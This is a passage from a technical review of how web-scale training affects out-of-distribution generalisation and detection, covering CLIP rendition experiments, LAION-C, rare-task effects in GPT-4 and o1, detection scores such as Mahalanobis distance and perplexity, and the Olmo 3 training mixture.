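| Natural images, 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
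| Natural images, 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0 | 39.6 |

The model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on them as the model trained on a random sample. The ratio of their accuracies was about 0.4 on most individual test sets and stayed close to that for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images.

The strict filter also discarded ambiguous images and more than half of the natural ones, so the natural set differs from a random sample in more than style. This is only a minor concern, because the mixed sets contain no images classed as ambiguous and still match or beat the random sample. Models learn something about drawings from photographs, since 17.8% accuracy is far better than guessing among hundreds of classes. Models trained on more natural images also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.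 However, part of the 17.8% may come from renditions that the filter missed, because a precision of 98% could leave about a million wrongly classified images among the 57 million.

The two studies are consistent if CLIP generalises from some sketches to others, but only weakly from photographs to sketches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues asked in 2023 whether CLIP can combine sketches of cats with photographs of dogs to recognise a sketch of a dog. Neither study settles this, because neither removed the sketches of one animal while keeping those of others. The 2024 result also comes from a small version of CLIP. The team expects it to hold for larger training sets but did not test any.

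### LAION-C

Corrupted photographs are also no longer out of distribution for models trained on web data. ImageNet-C, a standard test since 2019, consists of photographs with added blur, noise, weather effects and compression damage. These corruptions were out of distribution for networks trained on clean ImageNet images. But Li, Klein and colleagues easily found similar pictures when they searched the web collection LAION-400M for the corruptions' names (*LAION-C*, 2025). Many modern models also get such similar scores on ImageNet-C that it no longer distinguishes them well.

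Li and colleagues designed six distortions that they expected to be very uncommon even on the web, each at five intensities:

- Mosaic divides the picture into a grid, from 4 × 4 to 28 × 28, and replaces each tile with another photograph of similar average colour.
- Glitched moves 4 to 20 regions of the picture sideways and offsets the colour channels.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture as short coloured strokes.
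- Geometric shapes covers it with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles and stars.
- Stickers pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.
- Luminance checkerboard makes alternate cells of a 14 × 14 grid lighter and darker.

They applied these to 273 ImageNet photographs from each of 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, producing about 131,000 test images. They evaluated 58 vision models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024 that accept images. They also tested 19 people in a laboratory, for a total of 11,400 trials. In each trial, a person saw a picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a class. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the intensities. Guessing would give about 6%. EVA-G, a large vision model, had the best average.

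| Distortion | EVA-G | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 48.8 | 42.8 | 34.9 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Glitched | 70.8 | 65.1 | 46.2 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Vertical lines | 53.6 | 45.4 | 37.0 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 81.0 | 54.2 | 60.9 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers | 53.4 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 35.7 | 29.1 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 97.2 | 80.1 | 84.4 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
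| Average | 67.5 | 54.1 | 50.2 | 55.2 | 47.0 |

An older network, ResNet-50, averaged 19.9%. Li and colleagues see a change from a few years earlier, when people did far better than models on distorted pictures. The comparison with people is less direct than the averages suggest, because each participant saw only two distortions and the average for the best person therefore combines several people. The models also seem to solve the task differently from people. At the highest intensity, stickers and shapes cover more than 90% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect the models rely on what remains of the background. Agreement between human and model errors was no higher than about 0.45, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 means errors on exactly the same pictures.

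Low accuracy could mean that the distortion destroyed the information in the picture. To check this, they fine-tuned one large model on other photographs with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines. At the highest intensity of vertical lines, it rose from 19.4% to 90.0%. Most of the information was therefore still in the pictures, and the model had lacked experience with the distortions.

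The direct evidence that LAION-C is unfamiliar relative to LAION is weaker. Li and colleagues used the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart the features of two sets of images are, and found a distance from LAION of about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. This supports the claim that LAION-C is less familiar than ImageNet-C, but not that its distortions are absent from LAION. Photo mosaics and glitch art both exist on the web, so it is safer to call these distortions very rare than to say they lie outside the support of the training distribution. They may also become more common because the dataset is public, although Li and colleagues ask others not to train on it except for analysis.

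### Rare tasks and rare answers in language models

Rarity matters for text as well, even in tasks with a fixed rule. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, which makes it over 100 times as common in web text as a shift of 12. McCoy, Yao and colleagues predicted in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that language models would do better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones, and better when the correct answer is probable text.

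Their argument for the second prediction uses Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

Only one output fits the input for a cipher, but the last factor still matters because a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly gives some probability to wrong decodings. Suppose the model's learned cipher rules favour the correct sentence over a wrong one by 4 to 1, but the wrong sentence is ten times as probable in ordinary text. The product then favours the wrong sentence by 10 to 4.

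McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. They used sentences from a news site as probable answers and made improbable answers by replacing some of the words with unlikely ones and shuffling the order. The table gives some of GPT-4's results.

| Task | What varied | More probable version | Less probable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a simple cipher | The answer | 51% | 13% |
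| Reversing a list of words | The answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | The variant of the task | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding with a shift of 13 | The input | 21% | 11% |

GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence about something not exactly planned from the beginning when it was written in a shift cipher with a shift of 13. With a shift of 12, it returned "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The wrong answer is fluent English, so a user could not recognise the error from the wording.

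McCoy and colleagues claim that improbable cases are harder for these models, but do not claim that they are impossible. They mostly used plain prompts and note that step-by-step prompting can raise accuracy considerably. OpenAI had not disclosed the training data, so they used frequency in web text as a proxy for frequency in training.

The same team later tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model from September 2024 that was trained to reason through a problem before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that the model's accuracy still depended on how probable the answer was. In cipher decoding, accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

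At first, the effect of task rarity nearly disappeared. The model formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%. Because scores this high can hide a difference in difficulty, the team made two tasks harder. When all the words to be sorted began with the letter i, the model did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. It also decoded ciphers with a shift of 13 better than those with a shift of 12 when the answers were less probable. The model used far more reasoning tokens for the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks, but not for the other three pairs of tasks.

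These percentages are for models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do much better. A system that can write and run a short program could decode any shift equally well, and McCoy and colleagues suggest adding such components. But training for reasoning only reduced the effect of rarity and did not remove it, so familiarity is a matter of degree.

### Where the boundary lies

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the boundary of a distribution is vague, as in the sorites paradox, where it is unclear how many grains one can take from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. Some benchmarks count "African bush elephant" as out of distribution because the reference dataset has only the label "African elephant". Others count a picture of an athlete as out of distribution even though the athlete is wearing a T-shirt,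 which is one of the in-distribution classes. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) had the same difficulty when they considered removing all sketches, because they could not decide what to do with tattoos or with small drawings on objects in photographs.

Long and colleagues propose to measure how far an input has shifted instead of deciding whether it is in or out. They split an image's CLIP features into a part for content and a part for style. To learn the split, they used pairs of short texts that differed in only one of these respects. The degree of semantic shift is the distance to the nearest image in the reference dataset:

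D(x) = min over reference images x′ of dist(content of x, content of x′)

They computed the degree of covariate shift in the same way from the style features. With the thousand classes of ImageNet-1K as the reference, they sorted the images of the larger ImageNet-21K into eight levels of each kind of shift. For most detection methods, AUROC rose by nearly 40 points from the smallest semantic shift to the largest, so a method's score depends heavily on how many borderline images a benchmark includes. Style made much less difference in this test, but in a second test, on generated images, extreme styles such as papercut made many methods more likely to treat a picture as out of distribution.

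Measuring how far an input is from the reference data avoids an arbitrary cut-off in evaluation, but anyone deciding whether to trust an answer still has to choose one. The distance depends on which differences CLIP's features capture. It also ignores how common the nearest image is, so a single odd sketch in the reference data would make similar sketches look familiar. An unchanged question would have a distance of zero even if its answer had changed.

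### Whether scale makes the concept idle

If a web corpus contains a little of nearly everything and nobody outside the company can inspect it, a developer might ask only where the model fails, rather than what is out of distribution. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) moves toward this approach for image classifiers. It argues that the in-distribution domain is not well defined, so building a test set requires subjective choices. It suggests a less ambiguous option, which is to call a set of images out of distribution when the model's accuracy on it falls below a threshold chosen by the user.

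A developer can apply this definition without access to the training data, but it requires labels and applies to sets of inputs rather than to a single one. It also treats all failures alike, whether the uncertainty behind them is aleatoric or epistemic, so a set of images too blurred to identify would count as out of distribution even if the training set were full of similar images.

The retraining experiments support the other view, that scale only moves the boundary of what counts as out of distribution. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2024) conclude that web-scale training creates "the illusion of OOD generalization", since CLIP's accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when they removed renditions from its training data. Li and colleagues instead take the LAION-C results as evidence that the best models really have become better at handling unexpected input. The two conclusions conflict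 less than they seem to. Li and colleagues compared finished models that differ in size, training method and data, so their results cannot show how much of the improvement came from broader training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did isolate the effect of the data by filtering the training sets, but only for one small architecture and one kind of shift.

A larger and more varied corpus seems to reduce the problem for inputs that are absent, rare or newly combined, though how much depends on what it adds. It doesn't help with events after the cutoff. It may even make an outdated answer harder to correct, because a larger corpus is likely to contain more copies of that answer.

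## Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector can't catch a change in the answer to a question if the question itself stays the same, because the input is no different. Most unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones, however, and detection methods turn the difference into a single score. The user sets a threshold and either rejects every input on the wrong side of it or hands it to a person.

### Softmax, distance and likelihood

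The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, the highest probability that a classifier gives to any of its classes:

s(x) = max over c of p(y = c | x)

The maximum softmax probability measures how sure the classifier is about which of its labels fits. Similar methods use the entropy of the probabilities or the largest raw score (logit).

The Mahalanobis distance uses the features f(x), usually the numbers in the network's last layer but one. From the training examples, the user computes the mean features μ_c of each class and a shared covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely features vary around their class mean in each direction. The distance is then

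d(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

Suppose two features have variances of 4 and 0.25. An input 2 units from the nearest mean along the first feature has a distance of 2²/4 = 1, but an input 2 units away along the second has a distance of 2²/0.25 = 16. This score measures how far an input's features are from those of the training examples.

A generative model learns the distribution of the inputs and needs no labels. Its likelihood p(x) is the probability density the model assigns to an input x. For images, researchers often report −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, in bits per dimension, so a lower number means a more likely image.

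Besides AUROC, studies often report the false-positive rate at 95% acceptance. This is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when the threshold lets through 95% of familiar inputs.

### Features that a classifier never needed

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, a different team from the one behind LAION-C, argue that none of these scores answers what the user wants to know, which is whether the input comes from a different distribution. Their case has three premises:

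1. A classifier learns only what separates its own classes.
2. Uncertainty about an input's label is not uncertainty about its origin.
3. The likelihood p(x) alone does not determine the probability that x is out of distribution.

In one experiment, a network trained on CIFAR-10's airplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy on those classes. Its features for dogs, which were not in the training data, overlapped almost completely with its features for cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The training task did not require the network to learn the difference between a cat and a dog.

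For larger models, they estimated how much of the error comes from such overlap. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector could not do, and took the gap between its AUROC and 1 as the irreducible error. The familiar images came from ImageNet's thousand classes, and the unfamiliar ones came from other classes, collected in ImageNet-OOD. Even for the largest DINOv2 model, pretrained on web-scale data, the AUROC was below 0.95, an irreducible error of over 5%. "Irreducible" is a little strong, because a classifier with a curved boundary might separate features that a linear one cannot.

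Existing methods performed much worse than even that linear classifier, mainly because the Mahalanobis distance also counts directions irrelevant to the difference. Keeping only the most useful directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average across four ImageNet models. But choosing them required examples of the unfamiliar images, and directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and of wildlife and plant photographs.

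Training with an extra class for "anything else" has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class, but often failed to put hamsters and mice there.

### Doubt about the label and doubt about the origin

A photograph of a desk may show a keyboard, a mouse and a screen, each of which is an ImageNet class. A classifier should be unsure which label to choose, even though the photograph is familiar. Li and colleagues found that classifiers were less certain about ImageNet pictures with several valid labels, and that the uncertainty scores separated these pictures from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

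A classifier can be wrongly confident about an input that fits none of its labels. When a small network trained on cars and trucks was shown dogs, it labelled them as trucks, with about the same confidence as it had for real trucks. Across 14 image models and three sets of unfamiliar images, a threshold on maximum softmax probability that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted an average of 66.5% of unfamiliar ones. The rates for entropy and two other scores based on logits were also above 60%.

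These averages include several small, older networks. With the largest DINOv2 model, the softmax score missed 56% of ImageNet-OOD and 48% of the textures, and entropy missed 45% and 33%. Scale therefore helped considerably, but a detector that misses roughly a third to a half of unfamiliar images is still a weak safeguard.

Li and colleagues found even higher rates for text. They used BART, a language model from 2019, fine-tuned to predict whether one sentence follows from another. At 95% acceptance, the softmax score let through about 96% of sentence pairs based on image captions. This is less clearly a failure, because the pairs pose the same task in a different kind of text. If the model handles captions well, its confidence is justified.

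Li and colleagues warn against confusing detection with generalisation. Under covariate shift, a developer may prefer a model that still answers correctly to one that flags the input as unfamiliar. They tested outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to give equal probability to every class on unfamiliar images. This improved detection on most of the semantic shifts they tried but lowered accuracy by over 10% under covariate shift.

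### What a likelihood leaves out

Let π be the share of unfamiliar inputs among everything the system receives. Bayes' rule gives

p(OOD | x) = π p(x | OOD) / [π p(x | OOD) + (1 − π) p(x | familiar)].

A generative model trained on familiar data estimates only p(x | familiar), which is not enough to determine the probability that x is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar data follow one centred on 2, both with a variance of 1. The points 2 and −2 have the same density under the familiar data, 0.054. But if half of all inputs are unfamiliar, the probability of being unfamiliar is 88% at 2 and about 0.25% at −2.

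In this example, the likelihood under a perfect model of the familiar data detects unfamiliar inputs with an AUROC of about 0.86. A model wrongly centred far to the left of 0 does better, at about 0.92, because its density falls steadily towards the right, where the unfamiliar data lie.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) had already found a more striking failure. They trained Glow, a generative image model, on CIFAR-10 and measured the likelihood it assigned to other images.

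| Images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 3.464 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 2.389 |
| Images of a single constant colour | 0.589 |

Glow assigned higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to images of the animals and vehicles it had been trained on. The gap was 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits per image, since a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. Two other types of generative model did the same, and averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models made almost no difference.

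Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result to the spread of pixel values. Images of house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less, so they lie near the centre of the distribution, where the density is high. The derivation is an approximation for a simplified version of Glow, but it also correctly predicts that greying an image raises its likelihood.

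Reversing the score would not solve the problem. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) reports results for the likelihood of a diffusion model, a more recent type of image generator. With CIFAR-10 as the reference, the AUROC for house numbers was 0.091, so the model assigned the house number the higher likelihood in about 91% of pairs. With photographs of faces as the reference, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 images was 0.814. Reversing the score would therefore improve detection in the first test but worsen it in the second.

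Some researchers therefore measure typicality instead of density. In a standard normal distribution over d dimensions, the density is highest at the origin, but nearly all samples lie about √d from it. A test based on this distance would flag a point at the origin. Li and colleagues reply that the result depends on which property the user tests, because a test based on the average of the coordinates would find the origin typical, with an average of 0.

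The user must also decide which differences matter. Suppose the familiar data contain as many cats as dogs, but the cats belong to 10 breeds and the dogs to 1,000. A model that learns the frequency of each breed gives a typical dog breed a hundredth of the probability of a cat breed. Ordinary dogs then look unfamiliar, even if the user only wants to detect animals other than cats and dogs.

### Disagreement when familiar data grow

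Li and colleagues argue that disagreement between models, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, becomes worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as familiar data accumulate. With unlimited data, the distribution over a model's weights shrinks to a single point. Every model drawn from it then makes the same prediction on every input, so disagreement can't distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

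To demonstrate this, they kept the features of an ImageNet network fixed and trained only a final linear layer to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks. They used the Laplace approximation to represent uncertainty about that layer's weights. As the training set grew, the distribution over the weights narrowed, and detection of unfamiliar inputs worsened until it was almost as poor as a single model's.

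The argument assumes that familiar data eventually determine the model's predictions on all inputs. This is plausible for a linear layer on fixed features, where each weight affects many inputs. A full network can fit the same pictures of airplanes and trucks in many ways that give different predictions for a giraffe, and more such pictures may not rule any of them out. In the image networks of Rosso and colleagues, disagreement mostly fell with more data but did not become negligible.

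The argument also assumes that less disagreement means worse detection. For a linear layer with one output, the Laplace approximation gives the raw score a variance of

f(x)ᵀ (H + λI)⁻¹ f(x),

where the curvature H grows roughly in proportion to the number of training examples. Ten times as much data might lower the variance from 0.04 to 0.004 on a familiar input and from 0.4 to 0.04 on an unfamiliar one. A detector that ranks inputs by variance would do equally well in both cases. If the unfamiliar input has features in a direction that the training examples never use, H is zero in that direction and the variance there stays at 1/λ. More data would then make this input stand out more.

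The averaged prediction approaches that of a single model as the weights become more certain. Because the demonstration displays the maximum softmax probability of this averaged prediction, it shows that averaging over models helps less when data are plentiful, but not that disagreement itself must rank inputs worse. For example, Kirsch's wide networks disagreed less than narrow ones but detected clothing slightly better.

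These objections don't refute the claim that uncertainty about an input's label differs from uncertainty about its origin. If all the ensemble members classify a giraffe as a horse, they agree on the label no matter how much data they were trained on.

### Features from large pretrained models

The network that confused dogs with cats was trained on only three classes. Pretraining on thousands of classes is much more likely to produce features that tell animals apart, so a network pretrained this way may avoid part of the problem.

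Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, took vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a labelled collection with about 21,000 classes, and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar set, the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 96% and the maximum softmax probability reached 92%, compared with 85% for the best earlier method. The pretraining data did not account for all of this improvement, since a residual network pretrained on the same images reached only 82%.

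As in the test by Turkoglu and colleagues, the reference distribution is the fine-tuning set, CIFAR-100, not the pretraining data. A test with CLIP shows the role of knowledge from pretraining more clearly. When Fort and colleagues gave CLIP only the names of the CIFAR-100 classes, its AUROC was 69%. When they added the names of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, it rose to 95%, without any training on either dataset. CLIP could already recognise the unfamiliar classes, so adding their names was enough to improve detection.

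Li and colleagues found a related effect when they compared 54 models. Models whose pretraining included ImageNet-21k, the collection from which the ImageNet-OOD images come, were much better at detecting those images as unfamiliar, but their accuracy on the familiar classes was barely different. Part of the apparent improvement in detecting unfamiliar inputs therefore comes from recognizing things seen in pretraining.

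Fort and colleagues' experiment on bacterial DNA comes closer to testing classes that are new to the model. The familiar classes were ten groups of bacteria discovered before 2011, and the unfamiliar ones were sixty groups discovered after 2016. Pretraining a transformer on unlabelled DNA and then fine-tuning it raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance from 65% to 77%. The pretraining data included some other unfamiliar bacteria, from the validation set, but not the sixty test groups. This was still far below the 96% for images, but the two tasks differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to what the models had seen before.

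Barkley and colleagues used neither class labels nor fine-tuning. They passed an unlabelled sample of familiar images through a frozen DINOv3 model, the successor to DINOv2, and computed one mean and one covariance matrix for all the features together. A new image's score is its Mahalanobis distance from that mean. The table gives the AUROC for three sizes of DINOv3. SSB-hard and NINCO contain images that resemble ImageNet's classes but belong to other classes.

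| Familiar sample | Unfamiliar images | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.864 | 0.923 | 0.970 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | SSB-hard | 0.714 | 0.795 | 0.865 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | NINCO | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.908 |

They compared this distance with a more elaborate score, which uses a small diffusion model trained on the features to estimate the slope and curvature of the feature density near each input. On the two ImageNet tests, the average difference between the methods shrank from 0.093 with the small DINOv3 to 0.005 with the large one. Once the features are good enough, their quality seems to matter more than the formula.

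This partly answers the objection from Li and colleagues. Features learned from broad data need not miss the same differences as those of a classifier trained on three classes, and the user can choose the sample of familiar images that serves as the reference distribution. But the distance from that sample still depends on which differences the features record, and many errors remain on the harder tests.

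In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) used the training images of Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, as a practical reference for familiar data. They extracted features with several foundation models and estimated the density of those features. One unfamiliar set, Lost and Found, shows real objects lying on roads in otherwise similar conditions.

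| Features and score | AUROC on Lost and Found |
|---|---|
| Seven existing scores, on a network trained on Cityscapes | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, mixture of Gaussians | 0.76 |
| CLIP's ResNet-50, mixture of Gaussians | 0.90 |
| Swin transformer trained on ImageNet, normalizing flow | 0.86 |
| Grounding DINO's Swin transformer, normalizing flow | 0.95 |

A normalizing flow is a generative model of the same general type as Glow, applied here to features instead of pixels. Grounding DINO finds objects described in words. The matched pairs suggest that broader pretraining improved the detection of new objects, though the models also differ in their training objectives. Broader pretraining did not always help with weather. On images with dense artificial fog, the ImageNet ResNet-50 reached 0.92 and CLIP's ResNet-50 reached 0.85, while an existing gradient-based score reached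 0.98.

Keser and colleagues also checked whether the test images had been in the pretraining data. DINOv2's training data included both Cityscapes and ACDC, a set of street scenes in bad weather, yet DINOv2 was not among the best detectors. CLIP's training data are proprietary, so the claim that they contained none of the test images is based on how much those images differ from typical web pictures.

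Finally, they tested whether the score predicts errors. They took networks trained on Cityscapes, ran them on street scenes from India, and measured how well the predicted regions for roads, cars and other objects overlapped with the true ones. For a ResNet-50 network, the overlap was 43.6% on all the images and 49.4% on the quarter that the score rated most similar to Cityscapes. The score carried information about errors, but improving the overlap by about six percentage points required rejecting three quarters of the images.

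### Perplexity as a detector

A language model already provides a likelihood for text, because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Perplexity rescales this likelihood so that passages of different lengths are comparable:

perplexity = exp[ −(1/T) Σₜ log q(xₜ | earlier tokens) ]

Here T is the number of tokens. If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 64^(1/4) ≈ 2.83. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens.

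The logarithm of perplexity is the average loss per token, so perplexity reflects both the unpredictability of the text and the model's own error. A list of random serial numbers, for example, has high perplexity for every model, no matter how many such lists the model has seen. For their largest Pythia ensemble, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues assumed an irreducible loss that works out to 57% of the members' average loss. Even a perfect predictor would have this loss.

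Low perplexity is just as ambiguous, because it shows only that the model predicts the wording well. A phrase repeated many times is easy to predict, much as images of one constant colour had the highest likelihood under Glow. A common question still has low perplexity after its answer has changed.

Text probability is somewhat related to accuracy. When McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ciphers, it encoded probable sentences more accurately than improbable ones. But in their decoding task, accuracy depended on the probability of the answer, which appears in the prompt only in enciphered form. The enciphered text looks like gibberish whether the answer is probable or improbable, so the prompt's perplexity might not show which answers the model will get wrong.

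Post-training also makes the reference distribution less clear. A base model's probabilities approximate the frequencies in its pretraining corpus. Training on preferences or with reinforcement learning then changes those probabilities to favour certain responses, so a chat assistant's perplexity on a text no longer measures how familiar the text is from pretraining.

Barkley and colleagues tested a way to detect unfamiliar texts using language models' hidden states, which are their internal features, instead of perplexity. They averaged the hidden states over a text's tokens and computed the Mahalanobis distance of that average from an unlabelled sample of familiar texts. One test used CLINC150, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant, including some outside the tasks it supports. The other test involved distinguishing film-review sentences from text in other collections.

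| Model | AUROC on CLINC150 | AUROC on film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.791 | 0.965 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.856 | 0.939 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.867 | 0.934 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.903 | 0.951 |

Larger and newer models did better on the assistant's requests, but the much older BERT was still best on film reviews. The method can run before the model starts to write. The version with a diffusion model took about 5.4 milliseconds per request for the largest Qwen3 model tested, so an assistant could decline a request or pass it to another system without a noticeable delay. However, the method only flags requests that differ from the sample of familiar ones, and Qwen3 may be able to answer a request that the assistant does not support.

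## Describing a training corpus that is open

The distance scores for large pretrained models compare an input with a sample that somebody chose. To find out what the model learned from, a developer needs the pretraining data, which a few organisations publish. The Allen Institute for AI released the training data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 language models, which have 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. If the training distribution of any large language model can be characterised, it should be possible to do so for Olmo 3.

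### What it means to characterise a distribution

People use the phrase for at least four different tasks:

1. Listing: naming the sources and saying how much text each one supplies.
2. Counting: finding how often a word, phrase or document occurs.
3. Modelling: fitting a function that gives any text a probability under the distribution behind the corpus.
4. Measuring similarity: scoring how close a new input is to the corpus, in such a way that the model makes more errors on inputs with lower scores.

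Users could learn when to doubt an answer only from a similarity score of this kind, because a list of sources describes the corpus as a whole. Knowing that 7% of the tokens are code, for example, doesn't help them distinguish a correct program from a faulty one.

We can count how often a single input appears in the corpus, but the count is usually zero. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible sequences of ten tokens, and a corpus of 6 trillion tokens contains fewer than 10¹³ of them. Most possible sequences are nonsense, but most new questions are also absent word for word, whether or not the model can answer them. Counting shorter pieces avoids the zeros, but requires deciding which pieces matter and how to combine their counts, which amounts to choosing a similarity measure.

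The pretrained language model is already a probability model of the corpus, but its perplexity does not reliably predict its mistakes either.

### A weighted mixture of sources

A corpus with K sources has the distribution

p(x) = w₁p₁(x) + w₂p₂(x) + … + w_K p_K(x)

where p_k(x) is the probability of text x within source k and the weight w_k is that source's share of the training tokens. If source k offers n_k tokens and the developer uses each of them r_k times on average, then

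w_k = r_k n_k / Σⱼ rⱼ nⱼ.

An r below 1 means that the developer left out some of the source. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports the amounts for pretraining, and the shares and average uses in the table follow from them.

| Source | Tokens available | Share of available tokens | Share of training tokens | Average uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 8.14 trillion | 87.4% | 76.1% | 0.55 |
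| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 10.4% | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Code | 137 billion | 1.5% | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Web pages on mathematics | 34.1 billion | 0.4% | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| Papers in LaTeX format | 21.4 billion | 0.2% | 0.9% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 billion | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.7 |

The team chose the weights by training many 30-million-parameter models on different mixtures and measuring their loss on a set of test tasks. They fitted a regression for each task and searched for the mixture with the lowest predicted average loss, while limiting how often any source could be repeated. The weights therefore reflect what helped on those tasks and how much text was available, not how common each kind of text is in the world.

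Filtering also changes the distribution within a source. If a filter keeps text x with probability a(x), the new distribution is proportional to a(x)·p_k(x). The filters for Olmo 3 cut 252.6 billion web documents to 38.8 billion by removing, among other things, spam, very short pages and pages that a classifier did not recognise as English. Deduplication then removed exact and near copies, leaving 9.7 billion.

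Finally, the team put some repetition back by giving each document a quality score and, within each topic, repeating the best documents up to seven times and dropping the worst. Suppose 1,000 websites carry the same page and only one carries another. After deduplication, each page counts once. If the page from the single website then gets a high quality score and the copied page an average one, the model may train on the first page seven times and on the copied page once. The ratio between them would go from 1 to 1,000 on the web to 7 to 1 in training. Frequency on the web, which McCoy and colleagues had to use for GPT-4, can therefore be a poor guide to frequency in training.

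Even the cutoff date depends on the source. The general web pages run to December 2024, but the Wikipedia text stops in March 2023. An event from the summer of 2023 could be well covered in the web pages and missing from the Wikipedia text.

### Weights that change during training

The formula has one set of weights, but developers change the mixture during training. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes midtraining as a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses a smaller, higher-quality mixture while the learning rate falls. The table shows the stages for the version of Olmo 3 that reasons before it answers.

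| Stage | Amount | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | up to 5.9 trillion tokens | 76% general web pages |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens | 22% selected web pages, 58% synthetic mathematics, code, questions, reasoning and instructions |
| Long-context extension | 50 or 100 billion tokens | 66% midtraining data, 34% long PDFs |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 2.3 million examples | Reasoning and answers from other models |
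| Preference training | 200,000 pairs | A stronger and a weaker model's answers to the same prompt |
| Reinforcement learning | 105,000 prompts | The model's own answers |

Synthetic mathematics makes up 19% of midtraining data but only about 0.3% of pretraining and midtraining data combined. During midtraining, the 7-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics tasks rose from 23.5 to 59.8. Someone who knew only the combined data proportions would have had no reason to expect this gain.

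The learning rate also fell during midtraining, so new data may not explain the whole rise. Two trial runs of 100 billion tokens each give better evidence about the mixture. The run without mathematics, code or reasoning data scored 27.5 on mathematics, and the run without question-answering or instruction data scored 60.8. On multiple-choice questions outside science and technology, the first run scored 78.1 and the second 69.6. The mixture weights can therefore predict a model's broad strengths, but not which individual questions it will get wrong.

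A mixture may also work differently for another model. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an unsuccessful attempt to replicate the gains from Olmo 3's long-context mixture in a coding model.

Open data can also contain text written by closed models. Ettinger and colleagues used GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, two OpenAI models, to write some of the midtraining text. Anyone can read this text, but outsiders cannot inspect the data those models were trained on.

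Reinforcement learning goes further, because it has no fixed dataset of answers:

1. The program draws a prompt x from a fixed list.
2. The model, with its current weights θₜ, writes a group of answers.
3. A checker scores each answer. For mathematics it compares the result with a known solution, for code it runs tests, and for open conversation it asks another model for a score.
4. An update makes answers with above-average scores more probable, and the cycle repeats with the changed model.

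At step t, the training text has the distribution

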